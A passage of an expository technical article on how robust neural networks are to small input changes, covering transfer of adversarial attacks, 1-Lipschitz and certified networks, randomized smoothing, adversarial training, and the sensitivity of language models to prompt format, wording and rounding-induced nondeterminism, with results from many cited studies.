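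Superposition alone doesn't guarantee transfer, because two networks can pack the same features in different ways. Stevinson and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on correlations in the data. They trained networks from different random starts and compared the arrangements of their class directions.

| Correlations between inputs | Typical arrangement across networks | Attacks that transferred |
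|---|---|---|
| None | Varied widely | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | Partly shared | 33% |
| All classes linked in a ring | Nearly identical apart from rotation | 98% |

Rotating all the hidden directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. When features often occur together, the network has to keep them from interfering, which limits how it can arrange them. Image classes may impose similar limits, since the vision transformers' class directions also overlapped in similar ways across random starts.

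Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain how a network can learn real classes from images that look mislabelled. They suggest that the changes in those images encode interfering combinations of useful features. A second network could learn from these combinations only if its own features interfered in a similar way, so this explanation also depends on shared arrangements. Ilyas and colleagues' account is simpler here, because the second network learns a predictive pattern that is in the pixels themselves.

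The two accounts are compatible because Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data predict the label, while the superposition account describes how a network stores them. A network could pack fragile features into overlapping directions and be vulnerable for both reasons. Either cause is also enough by itself. The Gaussian classifier above has two perpendicular features and no superposition, yet it places its boundary close to the data. In the evidence-counting task, the network became fragile when it had to compress the classes, although the inputs contained no fragile pattern.

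## What happens when networks are forced to be less steep

Researchers can test whether steepness puts the decision boundary close to images by limiting a network's steepness during training. If it does, the boundary should move away from the images. Researchers either build a network whose slope cannot exceed a fixed limit, or set no limit and use adversarial training to push the boundary away directly.

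### Building a 1-Lipschitz network

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output never changes by more than the input does. Keeping every layer's norm at or below 1 is enough to guarantee this, because the product of the layer norms bounds the slope of the whole network. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) capped the layer norms during training to improve performance on new data, not resistance to attacks. With a low cap, their networks did almost as well on new data as on the training data, and the difference grew as they raised the cap.

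The simplest way to meet the limit is to divide each weight matrix by its norm, but this can weaken the signal. If a matrix scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, dividing by its norm, 2, leaves factors of 1 and 0.25. After ten such layers, a signal that always falls in the second direction shrinks to about a millionth of its original size.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so they preserve the length of every vector:

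‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

An ordinary training step would break this property. One solution, which Luo and colleagues review, is to train an unrestricted matrix A and use W = exp(A − Aᵀ) as the layer's weights. The matrix exponential exp(B) is the sum I + B + B²/2 + …, and exp(A − Aᵀ) is orthogonal for any A. In two dimensions, it is a rotation. Another solution repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which moves each singular value towards 1. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

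The activation function can also weaken the signal. ReLU never enlarges a change, but it erases changes in units that are off. Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of its two linear layers has a norm of √2, and reducing both norms to 1 changes the output to |x|/2.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* introduced GroupSort, which instead sorts the values within small groups of units. It rearranges values without losing any, for example turning (1, 3) into (3, 1). To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, and the result is exactly |x|.

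ReLU can also work if the layer adds its input back in, since x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks that do this can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, a single forward pass gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance from any input x to the decision boundary. The bound is |f(x)| for two classes with a single logit f, and the gap between the two largest logits divided by √2 for more classes.

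Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. In the ordinary network, a ResNet-56, the logit gap was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average rate of about 146. In the 1-Lipschitz network, the decision boundary was guaranteed to be at least about 0.24 away, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34. The ResNet-56's boundary was therefore less than a third as far away, even though its gap was 30 times as large.

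### Why a slope limit alone guarantees no useful distance

Béthune and colleagues point out that any network with a finite Lipschitz constant L becomes 1-Lipschitz if we divide its logits by L. As in the earlier rescaling example, its decisions, adversarial examples and guaranteed distances stay the same.

Limiting a network's slope therefore doesn't limit how complicated its decision boundary can be. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so this shows only that the network can fit almost anything. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out images, without batch normalization or dropout.

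Reaching that accuracy depended on the loss function. Béthune and colleagues multiply the logits by a number τ, the temperature, before computing cross-entropy. (Others divide by the temperature, which reverses its meaning.) An image at distance d from the boundary can have a logit of at most d in a 1-Lipschitz network with two classes, so its loss is at least

ln(1 + exp(−τd))

| Temperature τ | Lowest possible loss at d = 0.05 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 1 |
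|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| 100 | 0.0067 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

In an ordinary network, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by increasing the slope. With the slope fixed, training can reduce the lowest possible loss for an image only by moving the boundary farther from it. At a temperature of 1, increasing that distance from 0.5 to 1 still lowers the loss considerably, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from images the network already classifies correctly, even if the network then misclassifies others. At a temperature of 100, the loss is already small at a distance of 0.05, so training can bend the boundary closely around difficult images.

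This trade-off is most extreme at very low temperatures. The loss is then approximately ln 2 − τm/2, where τ is the temperature and m is the logit in favour of the correct class. Training therefore maximizes the average guaranteed distance, counting it as negative for misclassified images. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time on some pairs of classes that don't overlap.

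### Changing the slope limit

Multiplying the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by 32 gives a network with a slope limit of 32, so changing the temperature during training is equivalent to changing the limit. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) used this equivalence in *LiST* to train CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different slope limits, then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that are guaranteed to be at least the stated radius from the decision boundary.

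| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacks of length 0.5 | Correct answers that survive the attack | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 75% | 55.9% |
| Slope limit 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 66% | 62.1% |
| Slope limit 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 54% | 47.2% |
| Slope limit 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 48% | 30.8% |
| Slope limit 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 37% | 0.8% |
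| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 61.9% | 71% | – |

As the limit rose from 1 to 128, the share of correct answers that survived the attack halved. This is good evidence that how steep a network can get to reduce its loss affects how close the boundary lies to images. The ordinary ResNet-18 has a different design, so its much lower score may not be due to steepness alone. Khromov and Singh measured slopes of 106 to 756 in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and the low end of that range is below the loosest limit here, 128.

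The last column also shows how much the guarantee can understate robustness. With a slope limit of 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a logit gap of 25.6, which almost no image has. Yet a third of the test images survived attacks with perturbations more than three times that radius.

Chiron and colleagues also used the equivalence to choose the limit automatically. They wanted the network to be calibrated, meaning that when its confidence is 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, they calculated what number they would have to divide the logits by to make confidence match accuracy, then divided the slope limit by that number. On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10.

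Rescaling a trained network has a different effect from changing the limit during training. The 1-Lipschitz network in these experiments needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85 after training, far less than 35, because a network trained with a looser limit learns a different and more accurate function.

The automatically chosen limit gave 86.6% ordinary accuracy and 43.3% under attack, so good calibration did not produce the greatest robustness. Requiring a larger logit gap during training raised accuracy under attack to 53.0% and certified accuracy to 63.1%, but lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9%.

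### The best certified accuracies

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies so far for 1-Lipschitz networks on several datasets, with networks of up to two billion parameters. Each training step moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices. The networks mix information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of the features sideways, which cannot enlarge any change in them. The CIFAR networks also trained on images from a generative model.

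| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier network, which Lai and others published in 2025, reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255. Its ImageNet version had only 86 million parameters but also trained on generated images, which Hu and colleagues did not use for ImageNet.

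These radii are Euclidean lengths for the whole image, so 36/255 is about 0.14. That is more than 10,000 times the distance guaranteed for AlexNet in the earlier example, but spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by only about two thirds of one step on the 255-step scale. The usual attack limit of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean change about twelve times as long. On ImageNet, even a radius of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by only about two thirds of a step. Certifying that radius for 22.4% of images reduced ordinary accuracy to 41.0%.

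The guarantees also assume exact arithmetic. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and others formally verified a certification program and found exploitable errors in the code of an earlier one. In one demonstration, the earlier program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the guaranteed radius too large. Hu and colleagues train in low-precision arithmetic and restore exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data, so their guarantees depend on how well the whole procedure controls rounding errors.

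### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing limits steepness without changing the network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and reports the most common class. The average of these decisions changes gradually as the image changes, even if the original classifier's output jumps. Smoothing does this averaging at test time, unlike training on noisy images, which earlier sections described as a poor defence.

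If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common classes have probabilities p and q, the reported class stays the same for every change shorter than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Because p and q are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and raising that probability takes more computation.

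### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does not set a slope limit. It looks for network weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

minimize over θ: the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y)

In practice, a multi-step attack approximates the inner maximum, so the true worst-case loss may be higher than the loss the network trains on. Brau and colleagues stress that the method provides no guarantee.

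A nearly linear network with two classes shows how this objective affects slopes and logits. If an image has a logit of m in favour of the correct class and the local slope is g, the worst change lowers the logit to m − εg. Its loss is then

ln(1 + exp(−(m − εg)))

Suppose an attack can move the input by up to ε = 0.5, the logit is m = 5 and its slope is g = 20, so the boundary is 0.25 away. Doubling all the logits lowers the ordinary loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045 but raises the adversarial loss from 5 to 10. Shrinking all the logits lowers the adversarial loss, but never below ln 2, or about 0.69, unless training also reduces the slope relative to the logit. If g is 5 instead, the boundary is 1 away, beyond the attack's reach, and doubling the logits lowers both losses, so adversarial training doesn't entirely stop logits from growing.

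Chiron and colleagues' networks fit this pattern. On ordinary test images, the adversarially trained network's average confidence was 7.6 points higher than its accuracy, compared with 4.7 points for the ordinary network. Its logit gaps must still have been large on many images, so its boundary was probably more distant because its slopes were gentler. This evidence is indirect because they measured confidence instead of slopes.

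Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 61.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 points. The network with a slope limit of 16 had similar ordinary accuracy but was 46.1% accurate under attack. A slope limit applies everywhere, including regions far from any photograph, while adversarial training acts only around the training images. The limit results in lower accuracy under attack but provides a guarantee that adversarial training lacks.

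According to Brau and colleagues, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by Bartoldson and others, who trained on 300 million generated images. Brau and colleagues don't give the attack size for this figure, so it can't be compared directly with the certified accuracies. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained 2020 ResNet-50 with SiLU activations reached 42.3% against changes of 4/255 per value. Such changes can have a Euclidean length of about 6, far beyond the radii that 1-Lipschitz networks can certify.

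### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers are harder to constrain because dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse and colleagues kept a finite bound throughout training by limiting the weights and using Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a fixed norm.

Weight decay limits a weight matrix's norm when updates have a fixed size. If each step shrinks the matrix by a fraction ηλ and then adds an update of norm η, the norm can't grow beyond 1/λ, because at that size the shrinkage cancels the largest possible increase. Switching from the more common AdamW optimizer to Muon let the transformers reach the same performance with a smaller upper bound on their steepness.

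| Transformer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | below 10 | 21% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |

The last row matches the accuracy of an ordinary transformer, so keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy on internet text by nearly half. Accurate language models may still be far less steep than the bound of 10²⁶⁴, since the upper and lower bounds for ResNet-50 already differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The experiment shows how much accuracy a transformer loses when it must be provably smooth, but it doesn't measure how steep transformers are on real text. The constrained transformers trained stably without layer normalization, which ordinary transformers rely on.

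Brau and colleagues describe an earlier vision transformer, LipsFormer, which uses a scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product and simple centring instead of layer normalization. Its main benefit was stable training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues took ideas from transformer design for their image classifiers but left out attention.

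### What limits robust accuracy

More training data helps. Hu and colleagues trained a network with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. The extra images raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 3.2 points, so the gain was largest at the larger radius. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The data needed for further gains grows quickly, since ten doublings require about a thousand times as much.

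How a network uses extra data also depends on the training method. When Chiron and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images and used calibration to set the slope limit, the limit rose from 13 to 35. Ordinary accuracy rose from 71.7% to 86.9%, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two points, and certified accuracy fell from 37.4% to 25.8%. The added data made a steeper, more accurate network possible, and the calibration rule selected it.

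Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data, and even then the gains are modest. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at the smaller radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the larger one. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide, which gives about 16 times as many parameters, raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but doubling the depth to 128 layers added nothing.

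The method for keeping layers 1-Lipschitz seems to matter less. Seven earlier methods all had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at the smaller radius, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated CIFAR-10 images. The random-label experiment shows that optimization can find 1-Lipschitz networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Optimization could still be a limit, because fitting the data with a large logit gap is harder than fitting them at all. But Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was robust on most of its training images, and the main problem was extending that robustness to new ones.

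The distances that Yang and colleagues measured in CIFAR-10 are large enough for a robust classifier to exist, so the classification task doesn't seem to be what limits certified accuracy at these small radii. A network may still be unable to learn such a classifier.

At larger attack sizes, the task itself may set a limit. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law from Bartoldson and others in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at around 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the 74% network. Accuracy might level off because some altered images no longer clearly show their original class, or because these training methods have a limit of their own. The scaling law cannot settle which explanation is right, because it is extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude.

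## Small changes in the input of language models

Text can't change by a tiny amount the way an image can. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token. If δ is smaller than the distance between any two tokens, no other text is within δ of a given text. Every function of text therefore meets the definition of continuity, however erratic its outputs are.

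Continuity is only informative inside the model. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and a transformer turns the sequence of vectors into a logit, and then a probability, for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In a standard transformer with exact arithmetic, the steps from vectors to probabilities are continuous, and they also accept vectors that don't correspond to any token.

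The distance guarantee for image classifiers also applies to these vectors, but it covers replacing one word with another only if the guaranteed radius is larger than the distance between the two words' vectors.

### Inputs between tokens

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, gave six open language models inputs that lie between ordinary texts, without changing the models' weights. They first gave each token a duration, which can be a fraction. The duration d multiplies the token's weight in the attention average:

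weight of token s = d_s · exp(score_s) / (d₁ · exp(score₁) + … + d_n · exp(score_n))

If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. If two tokens have equal scores and durations of 1 and 0.5, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Shortening a token also shifts later tokens to earlier positions, because a token's position is the sum of the durations before it.

They then asked Llama 3 how many fruits are mentioned in the sentence "apple apple apple apple". As they shortened the duration of all four words together, the most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and the probabilities changed gradually in between. Across 200 counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration had no effect.

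Marro and colleagues conclude that the models treat language as continuous in a way people do not. But the gradual change follows from the formula, and part of the counting may too. Four identical tokens, each with a duration of one half, have the same total weight as two ordinary ones, apart from the effects of position. It is less obvious why the models gave sensible answers at other durations, such as 0.6, since they had never seen such inputs in training.

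The second kind of input blends the vectors of two tokens. As the blend moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether the input was red changed smoothly from yes to no, while it classified every blend as a fruit. Its answer for the most common colour was "green" partway between the two tokens.

To measure how sharp such transitions are, they asked yes-or-no questions about 50 pairs of objects and moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. They scored each transition by dividing the steepest slope of the answer's probability by that probability's full range. On a path of length 1, an even transition scores 1, and one confined to a tenth of the path scores about 10. The average was 6.2, and the models ranged from 5.0 to 9.3, so these transitions are uneven but far from abrupt.

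The measure can exaggerate sharpness. Half of the questions should have the same answer for both objects, so the probability may hardly vary on those questions, and a tiny fluctuation can produce a high score. In about 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some blend was at least 5 percentage points outside the range set by the two real words, so the model's answer for a blend isn't always a simple mixture of its answers for the two words.

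### Harmless changes of format and wording

Users can only change a prompt by whole tokens, so studies of ordinary use measure how much a model's accuracy changes when a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied separators, spacing and capital letters on 53 classification tasks. With ten random formats per task, the gap between the best and worst format had a median of 7.5 percentage points and could reach 76.

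Later studies varied other parts of the prompt:

- Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 154 contract clauses, with and without worked examples in the prompt.
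- *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no special instructions, with an expert persona, and with a fixed answer format.

| Model | Task | What changed | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Classifying stereotypes | Two colons | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | MMLU | Character between examples | 33.0% | 78.6% |
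| GPT-5.4 | Contract clauses | Worked examples | 53.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Law school test | Instructions | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5 | Law school test | Instructions | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The extreme scores can misrepresent typical behaviour. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so its worst score, with a question mark as the separator, was an outlier. Worked examples also add content, so the GPT-5.4 result doesn't isolate the effect of format. The law school results show that some models are very stable on some tasks, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for variation.

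A larger model isn't necessarily more stable. On a test of common-sense questions, Su and colleagues found that scores varied by 40 points between separators for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Naming the separator in the prompt helped, raising one Qwen model's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

Some of the sensitivity comes from how models write their answers, not from whether they can solve the problem. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), one prompt asked for the answer inside a box and used "ANSWER" as a placeholder. In 43.8% of its outputs, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder instead of giving an answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five output formats across four models and seven tasks, and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer.

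Rewording a problem changes the input more than reformatting it does. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times each on average, and tested eight open models on them. GPT-OSS-20B solved 94.8% of the problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in their original wording, but it solved only 38.0% in both the original wording and every rewording.

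Despite that drop, the model may still have done well on a typical rewording. If it had an independent 4.5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings, it would pass all 20 only about 40% of the time, which is enough to produce the drop. Rewording also turned wrong answers into right ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 61.8% as originally worded, but 93.6% in at least one wording.

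A second language model checked that each rewording kept the correct answer, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its judgments with people's, so some failures may come from rewordings that changed the problem. When they used other models to write and check the rewordings and to grade the answers, the average share of problems whose answers went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, but the ranking of the eight tested models hardly changed.

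### Whether format sensitivity means steepness

Removing a colon from a prompt is a small change to a reader, but it can shift the position of every later token and change the vectors throughout the network. A large change in accuracy after such an edit therefore doesn't show that the model is steep. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ten prompt formats apart using a model's last hidden layer, just before its first output token. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks they analysed, so the format can still be reliably identified from that layer.

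Accuracy also depends on the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Suppose the right answer's logit is 0.1 higher on each of 1,000 questions, and a new format raises the wrong answer's logit by 0.2 every time. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although the probability of the right answer falls by only about five percentage points on each question. The GPT-5.4 result could involve such a shift, because with worked examples the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions, when "yes" was correct for about half. But the yes rate alone doesn't determine how large the shift in the logits was.

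Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly from one format to the next. They made two single changes to a format in a row and found that accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about 33% of cases, as often as expected if the three accuracies were in random order. They measured each accuracy on 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points when accuracy is near 50%. Most single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points, so noise could have hidden some smoothness.

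### Steps that really jump

Some steps in a language model are discontinuous even when the network before them is continuous. One is greedy decoding, which picks the token with the highest logit, much as an image classifier reports only its top class. Many programs instead sample the next token from the predicted probabilities. A small change in the logits then changes the probabilities only slightly, though it can still change which token is drawn.

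Mixture-of-experts models have another source of jumps. Some of their layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. Suppose a router runs the more probable of two experts and multiplies its output by that expert's probability. If the experts output 3 and −1, and their probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, the layer outputs about 1.5. If a tiny input change swaps the probabilities, the layer outputs about −0.5.

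This jump happens inside the network, so it can make the logits themselves jump. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be discontinuous even in exact arithmetic, at inputs where two experts tie for the last place among those selected. When several experts run at once, the jump is usually smaller, because the expert being replaced supplies only part of the output.

Rounding adds many more jumps. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 binary digits after the leading one. Between 8 and 16, its numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the next number after 10 is 10.0625. If the logits for two tokens are 10.02 and 10.00, both round to 10, and the program has to break the tie by some fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in its list.

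If B comes first, the program picks B, although A had the higher logit before rounding. A tiny difference in an earlier layer could raise A's logit by 0.012, to 10.032. This is just past the midpoint between 10 and 10.0625, so it would round up and the program would pick A. Converting the rounded logits to a more precise format before comparing them doesn't help, because the digits are already lost. In the 32-bit format FP32, numbers near 10 are only about 0.000001 apart, so ties are much rarer.

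The tiny difference can come from adding the same numbers in a different order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

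### Different answers to identical prompts

Because of rounding, the same prompt can produce different answers even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model wrote 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

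Thinking Machines traces the differences to the other requests a server handles at the same time. The server processes requests in batches, and the fastest way to split up a long sum depends on the batch size. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. When the researchers fixed the order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, fixing the order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

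Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the operations a language model normally uses to produce text give exactly the same result each time they run on the same batch. The identical answers in Thinking Machines' test support its explanation. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues also fit that explanation, since the researchers varied the batch size as well as the number and type of processors.

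The experiment ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. One was a version of Qwen trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. In bfloat16, its outputs differed between set-ups on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In FP32, they differed on only 2.2%. The table shows how much accuracy varied, including on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

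| Model | Test | Standard deviation of accuracy, bfloat16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained for long reasoning | AIME | 9.15 points | 0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained for long reasoning | MATH500 | 1.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Ordinary Qwen 7B | AIME | 1.71 points | 0 |
| Ordinary Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 0.83 points | 0 |

The 9.15 points correspond to fewer than three problems, so the large figure partly reflects how short the contest is.

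In one pair of runs whose outputs diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Each probability changed by only about three percentage points, so the network had not responded steeply. The token changed because the two candidates had similar probabilities. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.125, which is two bfloat16 steps for logits between 8 and 16.

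### How one token changes a long answer

A language model reads its own output as it writes, so once two runs produce different tokens, their inputs differ too. A rounding difference has become a difference of a whole word, and later choices can separate the answers further. The inputs are now as far apart as two ordinary texts, so the answers can diverge even if the network isn't unusually steep.

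Longer answers give rounding more chances to change a token. If rounding did this independently at one token in 10,000, two runs would differ in about 18% of answers of 2,048 tokens and about 96% of answers of 32,768 tokens. Yuan and colleagues set these lengths as the limits for ordinary and reasoning models, respectively, though many answers were shorter. Length can therefore explain part of the greater variation in reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models.

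Two different texts can still reach the same result. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by only about one point between set-ups, although over 90% of the outputs differed. The difference in accuracy understates how often individual answers changed, because newly wrong answers can cancel out newly right ones.

Rounding could also account for some apparent effects of wording. The tests with identical prompts show that outputs can vary between runs even with greedy decoding. Thakur and colleagues ran each wording once with greedy decoding, which they say rules out this variation. Their strictest score is especially sensitive to it, because a problem doesn't count as solved if even one of about 20 attempts fails. Repeating the original wording 20 times under different server loads would show how many failures occur without rewording.
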